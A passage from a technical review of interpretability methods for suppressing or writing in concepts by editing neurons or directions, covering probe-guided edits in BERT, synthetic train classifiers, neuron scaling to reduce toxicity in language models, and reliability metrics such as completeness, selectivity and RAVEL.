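Here L is the probe's loss with respect to the answer they want it to give, and η is a small step size. They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where the missing word is "was" or "were" depending on the sentence's structure. When they edited BERT's activations so that a probe detected one structure or the other, the model's preferred word generally changed to match. A version of BERT trained to answer questions did not respond this way.

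With a linear probe, the gradient always lies along the weight vector w, so the neurons with the largest weights change the most. In the four-neuron example, moving the log-odds from 10.5 to −10.5 by plain gradient descent changes the activations to about (1.64, 0.10, 0.5, 2.98). This reverses the probe's prediction but lowers y only from 3.5 to 3.13.

A network's failure to respond may therefore mean only that the probe relied on neurons the network doesn't use. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe a layer that holds two copies of the same grammatical information. If the probe learns to use one copy and the later layers use the other, the edit changes only the unused copy. To test BERT for such redundancy, they split the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector into two halves and estimated how much information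 each half contained about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves contained about 2.2 and 2.6 units of information, and the whole vector only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

Their remedy is dropout, which hides a random part of the activations at each training step so that the probe cannot rely on one copy of the information. Edits based on these probes had larger effects on BERT's word predictions. They also affected some fine-tuned models in which the earlier method had found no effect. Dropout encourages a probe to use every informative neuron, as suppression requires, but it does not show which of those neurons the network uses.

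### Overwriting neurons or removing a direction

Erasure methods such as INLP remove a direction instead. If the direction u has length 1, the edit to an activation vector h simplifies to

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Removing a direction u from the activation vector h fixes one weighted sum, h·u, at zero, whereas overwriting k neurons fixes k coordinates. If u points along a single neuron's axis, removing it is the same as overwriting that neuron with zero.

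In the example, the probe's direction is u ≈ (0.37, 0.93, 0, 0.02), and h·u is about 1.74. The edit gives h′ ≈ (1.35, −0.62, 0.5, 2.96), so y falls from 3.5 to 2.83. The log-odds become −27 for every input, because only the bias is left. An input without the concept normally has log-odds of around −10.5, so setting h·u to zero is as arbitrary here as setting a neuron to zero. A better version moves the weighted sum to its concept-absent mean:

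h′ = h − [(h − μ₋)·u]u

where μ₋ is the vector of concept-absent means. With the probe's direction, this makes exactly the same change as the gradient method in the previous example, and y is again 3.13. With u along the difference of means, (2, 0.2, 0, 2), it moves the activations to the concept-absent means and y to 0.5. This is a perfect result only because the input started exactly at the concept-present means.

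Removing a direction deletes one number's worth of information, however wide the layer is, while overwriting 50 neurons deletes 50 numbers' worth. Overwriting is therefore more likely to erase other concepts that the same neurons carry, but it may hardly change a concept spread thinly over thousands of neurons.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of edit on four language models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They trained a linear probe for toxicity on the last layer's output and picked the 256 MLP hidden units whose contributions point most nearly in the probe's direction. They replaced each unit's activation with its average in a less toxic version of the model, made with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Overwriting the units reduced the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465 in GPT-2 Medium, but only from 0.496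 to 0.488 in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's weight vector from the last layer's output reduced the score to 0.310 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.335 in Llama, though it made Llama noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The comparison is not a fair test of overwriting, because DPO shifts most activations only slightly, so setting units to their post-DPO values changes them much less than zeroing does. But it suggests that toxicity isn't confined to a few hundred units, since the 256 units accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Much of the rest came from units that push the output away from toxicity and became more active after DPO. An edit that only turns down "toxic" neurons would miss these units.

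### Trains

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested overwriting most thoroughly on their synthetic pictures of trains, where a set of logical rules (an ontology) determines the right answer after each edit. The classifier recognises trains of "type A", which are either war trains (with both a reinforced car and a passenger car) or empty trains. An empty train has at least one empty wagon and contains only empty wagons and locomotives.

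De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite first compared four concepts that matter to the task with four that don't. The table gives the average scores of each concept's 20 best neurons. Accuracy measures how well a threshold on a single neuron's activation detects the concept. Separation is the overlap score, which is 1 when the neuron's two activation distributions do not overlap.

| Concept | Matters to the task | Accuracy | Separation |
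|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | Yes | 99% | 0.95 |
| Passenger car | Yes | 98% | 0.95 |
| Reinforced car | Yes | 99% | 0.96 |
| War train | Yes | 97% | 0.87 |
| Long wagon | No | 60% | 0.22 |
| Open-roof car | No | 61% | 0.23 |
| Long freight train | No | 67% | 0.32 |
| Mixed train | No | 84% | 0.67 |

The neurons predict mixed trains fairly well, although the task doesn't require it. This may be because, under the rules, a train with a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon is a mixed train, so neurons that respond to passenger cars will partly predict mixed trains too. Overwriting these neurons to suppress "mixed train" would probably suppress passenger cars instead.

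For the concepts that matter, the method selected between 10 and 40 neurons. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared three replacement values: the median, the mode, and values computed from a probe with the method of Tucker, Qian and Levy. They repeated the comparison with three ways of scoring neurons, including the rank correlation between a neuron's activation and the concept. The table shows how often the output was right after the edit, averaged over additions and removals, with the number of neurons in brackets.

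| How neurons were scored | Median | Mode | From a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 92.2% (24) | 87.3% (21) | 88.6% (17) |
| Accuracy | 98.0% (26) | 95.5% (21) | 91.6% (15) |
| Separation | 98.0% (16) | 97.3% (18) | 89.7% (11) |

The median did best with every score. In De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's 2023 experiments, the values from a probe had done much worse, giving the right output for only 65 per cent of pictures when the concept was "war train", compared with 99 per cent for the median. The researchers suggest that the concept neurons are highly redundant, so the probe learns to use a few of them and the method leaves most of the others unchanged. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found the same problem in BERT.

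The main results cover four situations. In the first two columns, the edit writes the concept in, and in the last two it suppresses the concept by writing in the concept-absent medians.

| Concept | Added, output should stay | Added, output should change | Removed, output should stay | Removed, output should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Passenger car | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
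| Reinforced car | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute the lower figures for passenger cars to the one-sided link between two concepts, since writing in "passenger car" rarely switches off "empty train". A train that gains a passenger car is no longer empty and may no longer be of type A, but if the network still represents the train as empty, its output stays the same. In that case, the edit has worked as intended and exposed a gap in what the network learned.

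The high scores for leaving the output unchanged deserve some caution. The 2023 version of this test used only type A trains, and removing "passenger car" correctly left the answer unchanged in just 74.5 per cent of cases. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suspected that the network had learned a spurious correlation. The 2025 test is not restricted to type A trains, so it may include many pictures whose classification was never likely to change.

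The method needs few examples. With 60 labelled pictures, including those used to set the threshold, more than 90 per cent of outputs were right, and accuracy levelled off at around 300 pictures. Overwriting could also correct the classifier's mistakes. In some of the type A trains it missed, a probe showed that it had failed to detect a reinforced car. Writing in that concept corrected 96.1 per cent of these cases.

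### Traffic signs and dogs

In a harder test using real photographs, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a classifier to sort German traffic signs into four groups: road closed, other prohibitions, the end of all restrictions, and the end of a specific restriction. A "road closed" sign is blank inside its red ring, while most other prohibition signs have a black symbol there. Removing the concept "black symbol" should therefore make the classifier label some of those other signs "road closed".

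Removing the black symbol changed the output as it should in 96.0 per cent of cases, and removing the black band that marks the end of a restriction did so in 94.7 per cent. The output stayed the same in more than 99 per cent of the cases where it should have. Removing the symbol required overwriting 148 neurons, compared with 43 for the band, perhaps because prohibition signs carry many different symbols. These are good results on real images, but traffic signs are standardised, and the network's four answers follow almost directly from the two concepts.

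The second test used MobileNetV2, a classifier with about seven million neurons, on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The concept was the face of a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog. Covering the faces reduced the classifier's accuracy on photographs of the breed from 70 to 36 per cent, and writing the concept into 109 neurons raised it to 64 per cent. In a separate set of 329 ridgeback photographs that the classifier had got wrong, writing in the concept corrected 48 per cent.

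These experiments only add a concept, so they are not evidence that overwriting can remove one from a network trained on everyday photographs. The face of a particular breed is also closely related to the label "Rhodesian ridgeback". Some of the 109 neurons may respond to the breed in general, so overwriting them with their typical values could restore the label without restoring anything specific to faces.

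### Turning neurons down in language models

No set of rules determines what a language model should output after an edit, so experiments usually measure how much unwanted text the model produces and how much the edit damages everything else. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce toxic language with AurA, which scales neurons down instead of replacing their activations with constants. A neuron here is one output of a linear layer in an MLP block, so the term covers both hidden units before the nonlinear function is applied and coordinates of the block's output vector.

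Suau and colleagues collected 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each comment. They scored the neurons by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment produces a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AurA then multiplies the activation of every neuron that scores above 0.5:

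a′ⱼ = αⱼaⱼ, where αⱼ = 2(1 − AUROCⱼ)

The method multiplies a perfect detector's activation by 0 and halves the activation of a neuron that scores 0.75. The analyst doesn't have to choose how many neurons to suppress or how strongly to suppress them. Because αⱼ is the same for every input, the analyst can also make the change permanent by multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by αⱼ.

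In the four-neuron example, the scores are about 0.998, 0.921, 0.5 and 0.760, so the multipliers are 0.005, 0.16, 1 and 0.48. AurA reduces y from 3.5 to 0.73, close to the ideal 0.5. But it also reduces y from 0.5 to 0.24 on a typical input without the concept. Unlike overwriting with a constant, scaling preserves some of each neuron's variation. It still pulls activations towards zero, so it works best for neurons that are near zero when the concept is absent.

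To test the method, Suau and colleagues had models continue each of 5,000 prompts 25 times and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. They measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. For comparison, they also set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. For each model, they chose the number of neurons that reduced toxicity the most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

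| Model | Toxicity: original | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity: original | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

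AurA roughly halved toxicity in several models and raised perplexity only slightly. It was clearly better than zeroing in the first three models, but zeroing removed more toxicity in Llama 2 and Mistral. In Llama 2, zeroing also lowered the average score on common-sense tests from 0.531 to 0.489, while AurA left it almost unchanged. Zeroing caused no such drop in Mistral.

AurA's main advantage is that it avoids searching for the right number of neurons, since a wrong choice can severely damage the model. In MPT-7B, zeroing every neuron that scored above 0.5 raised perplexity from about 6 to more than 1,000. Multiplying a tuned number of neurons by 0.5 reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for AurA, but increased perplexity more. The choice of neurons also matters. Scaling down random neurons made the model worse at predicting text and hardly changed its toxicity.

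AurA also halved toxicity on average when instructions encouraged the model to be offensive. It failed with some instructions to be unethical and foolish, and Suau and colleagues suggest that the toxic comments they used may not have covered those concepts. *SGM* (2025) applies the same scaling rule in models that process both images and text, but only to neurons whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

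### How reliable is neuron-level control of toxicity?

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Experts* that most of the neurons AurA treats as detectors of toxicity are barely better than chance. In the four models they examined for this, between 11 and 23 per cent of neurons scored above 0.5, but only 4 to 9 per cent scored above 0.55. This would be a serious problem for a method that set all these neurons to zero, but it matters less for AurA, because a neuron that scores 0.52 keeps 96 per cent of its activation.

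If most neurons had nothing to do with toxicity, about half should score slightly above 0.5 and half slightly below. So few score above 0.5 that the two sets of texts probably differ in some systematic way. One possible difference is length, if the score again uses a neuron's highest activation, since a longer text gives every neuron more chances to reach a high value. AurA leaves all the neurons below 0.5 unchanged, though some may also be informative because they become less active in toxic text, like the units that Yang and colleagues found pushing away from toxicity.

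Shaik and colleagues also ran AurA, with mixed results. In Falcon-7B, it cut the share of toxic output from 9.7 to 2.9 per cent and raised perplexity only from 9.0 to 10.3, much as Suau and colleagues had found. In Llama 2, the share fell from 11.1 to 3.6 per cent, but perplexity rose from 6.2 to 19.3, compared with a rise of about 2 in the original experiment. In Mistral, toxicity fell by only a third. The method seems sensitive to the model and to details of the set-up. Their results for zeroing were far worse, with a perplexity of more than 43,000 in Llama 2, but they probably zeroed many more neurons than were zeroed in the tuned version in the original comparison.

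They argue that AurA is brittle because it doesn't distinguish neurons that detect toxicity in a text from neurons that produce it. A model may need the detecting neurons to understand an insult or decline to repeat it. Shaik and colleagues instead decompose the weights of the model's final layer, which turns activations into word probabilities, and weaken the directions that are most active before toxic words. In Llama 2, this cut toxicity to 4.7 per cent with a perplexity of 9.8, much better than the 19.3 they measured for AurA. In Mistral, it removed more toxicity than AurA but also raised perplexity more. These results support choosing units by their contribution to the output, but don't show that neurons are always the wrong units to edit.

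### When the probe moves and the output doesn't

The toxicity scores and perplexity figures don't show whether the model's internal representation of a concept changed along with its output. *Psychological Concept Neurons* measured both the representation and the output in Llama 3 8B. The model had to read one of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and name which of five traits it described: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality or open-mindedness. The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify the trait from the model's residual stream.

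They overwrote the top 30 per cent of MLP hidden units for a trait. They took the high value from each unit's activations on statements about that trait, and the low value, the 1st percentile, from its activations on statements about other traits. With only 48 such statements per trait, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest activation they observed, so the edit pushes units well below their typical value when the concept is absent.

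To test the effect on the probe, the researchers edited only layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, and counted only statements it had classified correctly before the edit. Strengthening a trait shifted the probe's answer towards that trait and rarely towards any other. Suppressing the correct trait spread the answers over the other four, and the probe chose the trait the researchers were aiming for only about a quarter as often as it chose the other wrong traits combined. The researchers count those other answers as unwanted spillover. If the aim is only to suppress the correct trait, these answers are expected, because removing evidence for extraversion, for example, gives the probe no reason to prefer any particular alternative.

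Combining the two edits worked best, and for some traits the probe gave the intended answer more than 80 per cent of the time. The model's own answers were much harder to control. Even when the researchers edited units throughout the model, it gave the intended answer at most about 50 per cent of the time. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce. Edits aimed at agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead, possibly because extraversion's units overlapped more with those of other traits. Edits aimed at conscientiousness and open-mindedness had only weak effects.

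Editing layer 16 alone gives the clearest evidence of a gap. It changed the probe's answer in most cases for some traits, but the model itself almost never gave the intended answer. The probe reads the residual stream at the edited layer, while the model's answer also depends on every later layer. Those layers may recover the correct trait from units that the edit didn't change, or from the words of the statement, which attention blocks can still access. The probe may also rely on a direction that the model doesn't use to choose its answer, as in the four-neuron example.

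## Tests that only the intended concept was suppressed

An edit meant to suppress stripes may lower the probability of "zebra" by damaging the network in general. To rule this out, an analyst can check whether the edit affected other concepts, general ability or outputs that should have stayed the same, and can compare it with random edits. Some of these tests are much harder to pass than others.

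### Other concepts and general ability

The simplest test compares the change in the target concept with the change in other concepts. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) gives two examples of failure in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Setting the 23 neurons selected for "Van Gogh" to zero removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts. Setting the 14 neurons selected for "dog" to zero did not stop the model from drawing dogs.

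Comparing tasks at a single edit strength can mislead, because almost any edit damages everything if it includes enough neurons. Adding neurons gradually is more informative, because it shows which ability fails first. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models that process both sound and text, in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They selected neurons (hidden units of MLP blocks) that responded both to recordings with a given label, such as angry voices, and to written descriptions of that label. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the models on recognising animal sounds, emotions, speakers' gender and spoken languages. In two of the models, the target task deteriorated before the unrelated ones for all four targets. In the third, this happened for only two. Because each task was targeted in turn,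 the results for the first two models can't be explained by one task being more fragile than the rest.

This test covers only the concepts that the analyst thought to include. Researchers therefore add a check on general ability, such as perplexity on ordinary text or accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes such a check in a test that measures how thoroughly dangerous biological knowledge can be removed from a language model. The test discards every setting that reduces accuracy below 99 per cent on unrelated MMLU questions that the model could previously answer, and scores the most thorough removal among the remaining settings.

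Averages over general text can hide severe damage to a rare concept. If an edit ruins a concept that matters for one word fragment in 1,000, and raises the loss there by 3, the probability of the correct fragment falls to about a twentieth of what it was. Yet the average loss rises by only 0.003, and perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per fragment, rises from 9.00 to 9.03.

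### Comparing with random edits

Another common control is to overwrite the same number of randomly chosen neurons. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) switched off 20 MLP units per layer in a small language model, or 0.12 per cent of the total. Switching off units chosen for their importance to a task reduced performance by 23.5 per cent on average, while switching off randomly chosen units barely reduced it.

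Overwriting random neurons is a weak control, because most neurons matter little for any particular input. Comparing against it can show that the selected neurons are important, but not that they are important to the concept in particular. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. A selection that happened to include one would do far more damage than random neurons, but the damage would not be specific to any concept. The researchers also tried stricter controls, using random neurons from the same kinds of component and neurons with unusually large weights. Neither came near causing a full collapse, which confirms that the keystone neurons are special, but only a comparison across concepts can show whether their effect is specific to one.

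Equal numbers of neurons also don't guarantee edits of equal size. In the four-neuron example, writing in concept-absent means moves some neurons ten times as far as others. An analyst who selects neurons by the difference of means will therefore usually make a larger change than a random edit does. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) corrects for this in an experiment with sparse autoencoder features. If s is the total contribution of the selected features to the residual stream, the researchers add other features in random order until their contribution r is about as long:

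| ‖r‖ − ‖s‖ | ≤ τ‖s‖

For example, if the tolerance τ is 0.1 and the length ‖s‖ is 5, r must have a length between 4.5 and 5.5. For MLP hidden units, overwriting changes the block's output by the sum of (vⱼ − hⱼ)dⱼ over the selected units, and the analyst can match the length of this change.

Such controls sometimes undermine a result. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes edits to attention heads that should lower the difficulty predicted for hard problems by a probe trained on separate data. In a Llama model, editing the selected heads lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.273. Editing heads with similar activation sizes lowered it by only 0.056, and editing random heads raised it by 0.010. In a Qwen model, however, editing the selected heads lowered it by 0.135, less than editing the size-matched heads (0.158) or random heads (0.370).

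Several random sets are better than one, because their effects vary. Lin and colleagues used five for each label when they tried to make their models report a sound that was not there. They shifted the units selected for "happy" by the difference between average activations for two written descriptions, then played silence. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni, answered "happy" every time, up from 20 per cent without the edit. With the most effective random set, it answered "happy" 45 per cent of the time, so part of the effect did not depend on choosing the right units. Across all models and labels, the selected units did significantly better than the random sets in 42 of 72 cases. Five random sets are too few for a test based on rank alone, since the selected units would come first by chance one time in six, so for individual labels they used a test that assumes the random results follow a bell curve.

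### Outputs that should not change

Random controls show whether an effect is unusually large, but not whether it is correct. Testing correctness requires inputs whose correct output after the edit is known, as in de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's pictures of trains. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, propose a test of this kind that needs no logical rules. They train a classifier only on examples that share one value of the concept, such as tweets by people of one gender, so it cannot learn to use gender to predict the answer. They then remove gender from its activations. The classifier's answers should stay the same, so any loss of accuracy is a side effect.

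An edit that does nothing also passes this test, so the analyst must also test inputs whose output should change. Comparing probabilities as well as labels also helps. If the probability of "horse" drops from 0.99 to 0.55 on a photograph of a brown horse, the label stays the same even though the edit has affected something other than stripes.

### Validation probes

A change in a concept shows up in the outputs only if the task depends on that concept. Researchers can check the activations directly with a validation probe, which is not used to choose or make the edit. The probe used to select the neurons would be a poor test of that selection. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, train validation probes on separate examples and use them to define completeness and selectivity as numbers between 0 and 1.

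Both definitions use the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q:

δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Completeness depends on what the edit is meant to achieve. If it should remove all information about a concept with k possible values, the ideal is for the validation probe to give each value a probability of 1/k:

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ(probabilities after the edit, equal probabilities)

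The factor k/(k − 1) makes the lowest possible score 0. If the edit should write in a particular value instead, the ideal is for the probe to be certain of that value:

completeness = 1 − δ(probabilities after the edit, certainty of the new value)

Selectivity measures how far a validation probe for another concept moves from its original answer:

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities after, probabilities before)/m

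Here m is the furthest the probabilities could have moved, which is the larger of the highest original probability and 1 minus the lowest original probability. If there are several other concepts, Canby and colleagues average the selectivity scores across them.

Suppose an analyst removes a concept with two values, and the concept's validation probe then gives those values probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The distance from equal probabilities is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2(0.2) = 0.6. If the probabilities for another concept move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, the distance is 0.15. Here m is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.83.

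Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with the harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

In the example, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.6 × 0.83/1.43 ≈ 0.70. It is low whenever either score is low. For instance, an edit that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1 and, if the probe was already certain of the concept, a completeness close to 0. The harmonic mean is then close to 0, while the ordinary average is about 0.5.

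### Removing a value and writing in the opposite one

Canby and colleagues used these measures to compare six methods on BERT. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" with "locks" or "lock". The target concept was the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy". The other concept was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", which should not affect the verb.

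They used 40 per cent of the sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40 per cent to train the validation probes, and 20 per cent for testing. They made the two concepts statistically independent in the validation probes' training data, so that detecting one concept would not help a probe predict the other. They left the concepts correlated in the training data for the probes that guide the edits, because analysts often cannot eliminate such correlations. In the final layer, the validation probes were right 99.4 per cent of the time for the subject and 88.4 per cent for the other noun.

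Two of the methods, INLP and RLACE, remove information. RLACE looks for the directions whose removal most hinders a linear probe. The other four methods write in the opposite value. AlterRep trains the same probes as INLP but pushes the activations to the other side of the probes' boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe. The table shows the final-layer results, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest harmonic mean.

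| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Write in opposite | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Write in opposite | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Write in opposite | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Write in opposite | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures at every layer. The gradient methods had the highest harmonic means in layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12, and AlterRep had the highest in the last three. The removal methods had the lowest at nearly every layer. The scores were also somewhat related to BERT's behaviour. At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, whereas the removal methods had less consistent effects.

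AlterRep and INLP give different results even though they use the same probes. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself causes the problem. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so removing number creates activations unlike any in the validation probes' training data. The probes' outputs on these activations may therefore be unreliable.

Part of the gap may also come from how completeness is defined for removal. About 70 per cent of the subjects were singular, and Canby and colleagues kept this proportion in the validation data. A probe given no information about number might output the proportions it was trained on, and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would limit completeness to 0.6 even if removal were perfect. Canby and colleagues argue that equal probabilities are the right ideal because a probe's output should reflect what the model represents, not which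 answer is most common, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Using equal numbers of singular and plural subjects in the validation data would reduce the problem.

The experiment covers one fairly small model and two grammatical properties, and only about 17 per cent of the sentences contain the kind of noun used to measure selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same measures to two other language models, but only to methods that write in the opposite value. On sentences from the same collection, AlterRep's harmonic mean was 0.77 in Llama 3 8B and 0.49 in the much smaller Pythia-70M, where FGSM and PGD both reached 0.61. A new method that uses the gradient of the model's own word scores instead of a probe reached 0.87 and 0.89 respectively in the two models. AlterRep's lead in BERT's final layer does not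 hold for every model.

### Applying the measures to neurons

All six methods in the BERT experiment can change the whole activation vector, so their scores don't predict how well overwriting a few neurons will work. The definitions still apply, because a validation probe needs only the activations after the edit, but an analyst must decide which version of completeness to use. Overwriting neurons with zeros or overall means is an attempt to remove information, while using concept-absent values is closer to writing in the value "absent". If a validation probe gives stripes a probability of 0.02 after an edit with concept-absent values, completeness is 0.98 by the formula for writing in a value but only 0.04 by the formula for removal. The lower score doesn't mean that suppression failed.

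Training a validation probe on separate data may not make it independent enough. Two probes of the same type on the same layer will often give weight to the same neurons, so overwriting those neurons changes both outputs simply because both are computed from them. Using a different type of probe helps. In the experiment on perceived difficulty, the measured effect of the selected heads in Qwen was −0.135 with one independent probe and +0.023 with a probe of another type. It also helps to place the validation probe several layers after the edit, where its output changes only if the layers in between respond to the overwritten neurons.

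### Concepts that occur together

Edits often damage other concepts because the two concepts occurred together in the examples. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use the wrong concept even when the right one is sufficient for perfect accuracy. Consider two neurons, one for gender and one for profession, and four people with these activations:

| | Gender neuron | Profession neuron |
|---|---|---|
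| Woman, nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, professor | 3 | −1 |
| Man, professor | −1 | −1 |
| Man, nurse | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the gender neuron alone separates the women from the men, but the probe with the widest margin gives both neurons equal weight. If the probe uses only the gender neuron, the closest cases (the female nurse and the male professor) are each 1 from the boundary. With equal weights, they are √2 ≈ 1.41 away, and the other two people are no closer. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards this widest-margin solution as training continues.

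An analyst who ranked neurons by these weights would overwrite both, removing profession along with gender. Removing the probe's direction instead is no better. It changes the female nurse from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which erases her profession too. It changes the female professor from (3, −1) to (2, −2), which leaves much of her gender in place and exaggerates her profession.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that had never had a chance to learn the concept. In one experiment on real text, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "never". They varied how often the two labels agreed, from 50 per cent of the time (no correlation) to nearly always. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of agreement except 50 per cent. In experiments on tweets, where the concepts were the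 author's gender or race, accuracy on the main task fell below 60 per cent whenever the two labels were correlated.

Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In a test on artificial text, the classifier's task was to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. When the task and concept labels agreed in 80 per cent of cases, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to drop. The classifier had not relied on length before, so trying to remove length caused it to start. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a concept, and amnesic probing relies on this evidence.

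The most direct remedy is to make the two concepts independent in the data. In a dataset of 90 female nurses, 90 male professors, 10 male nurses and 10 female professors, keeping 10 from each group makes gender useless for predicting profession, but it discards 160 of the 200 examples. Kumar and colleagues also suggest writing new examples in which only the concept changes, such as the same biography with a different gender. SPLINCE, the erasure method that protects a chosen label, needs no change to the data, and Holstege and colleagues found that it helped most when the two concepts were strongly correlated.

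Kumar and colleagues offer a way to check whether a classifier still relies on a correlated concept. They measure its accuracy on the minority groups, here male nurses and female professors, and compare it with that of a classifier trained without the correlation:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on minority groups)/(accuracy of the clean classifier on them)|

If a gender probe is right for 60 per cent of these people and a clean probe is right for 80 per cent, the score is 0.25. An analyst can calculate the score before overwriting any neurons.

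### Testing cause and isolation together

Balanced data can't separate two concepts that the network itself represents together. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test for this in *RAVEL*, using facts about people, places and things. They change one fact and check that the model's answer changes to match, while its answers about other facts stay the same. For example, to change the continent of Paris, they run a language model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the selected part of its activations, and paste it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The model should answer "Asia". They then make the same edit on "People in Paris speak", and the model should still answer "French".

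Huang and colleagues define three scores:

Cause = share of prompts about the target fact on which the answer changes as intended

Iso = share of prompts about other facts on which the answer stays correct, averaged over those facts

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

Cause resembles completeness and Iso resembles selectivity, but both measure the model's own answers instead of a probe's. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on five kinds of subject, including cities and Nobel laureates. Here, a neuron is one coordinate of the residual stream at the last word fragment of the subject's name. The table shows the average Disentangle score, in per cent, for subjects and for prompts that did not appear in training.

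| What the edit copies | New subjects | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions found with a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons chosen for Cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons chosen for Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions chosen for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions chosen for Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

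Individual neurons did worse than directions trained for the same purpose, but slightly better than directions found with a probe. This suggests that the results depend on whether units are selected by the effect of changing them, as well as on the kind of unit. For all the methods, copying more of the activations generally raised Cause but lowered Iso.

The Disentangle score, an average of Cause and Iso, can make a poor method look better than it is. An edit that does nothing leaves every other fact intact, so its Iso is 100 per cent for prompts the model answers correctly, and it scores about 50 even if its Cause is 0. Several methods in the table score no better than that. They do change the target fact, but the average alone can't show this. A harmonic mean would give the edit that does nothing a score close to 0.

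No method that used labelled examples could separate certain facts. A city's country and language tended to change together, as did its latitude and longitude, while language and continent could change separately. The best method changed a city's country with less disturbance to other facts at later layers, with Iso rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. If suppressing one concept always disturbs another, an analyst should therefore try a later layer before blaming the selection of neurons. However, RAVEL always replaces one value with another, so it doesn't measure how well a method can suppress a concept without replacing it.

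### Benchmarks that rely on probes

SAEBench includes two tests that take less compute and use only probes and stored activations. Karvonen and colleagues designed them to evaluate setting sparse autoencoder features to zero, but an analyst could apply the same calculations to neurons.

Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The test sets the features most associated with gender to zero and measures how accurately the probe then predicts profession in balanced data:

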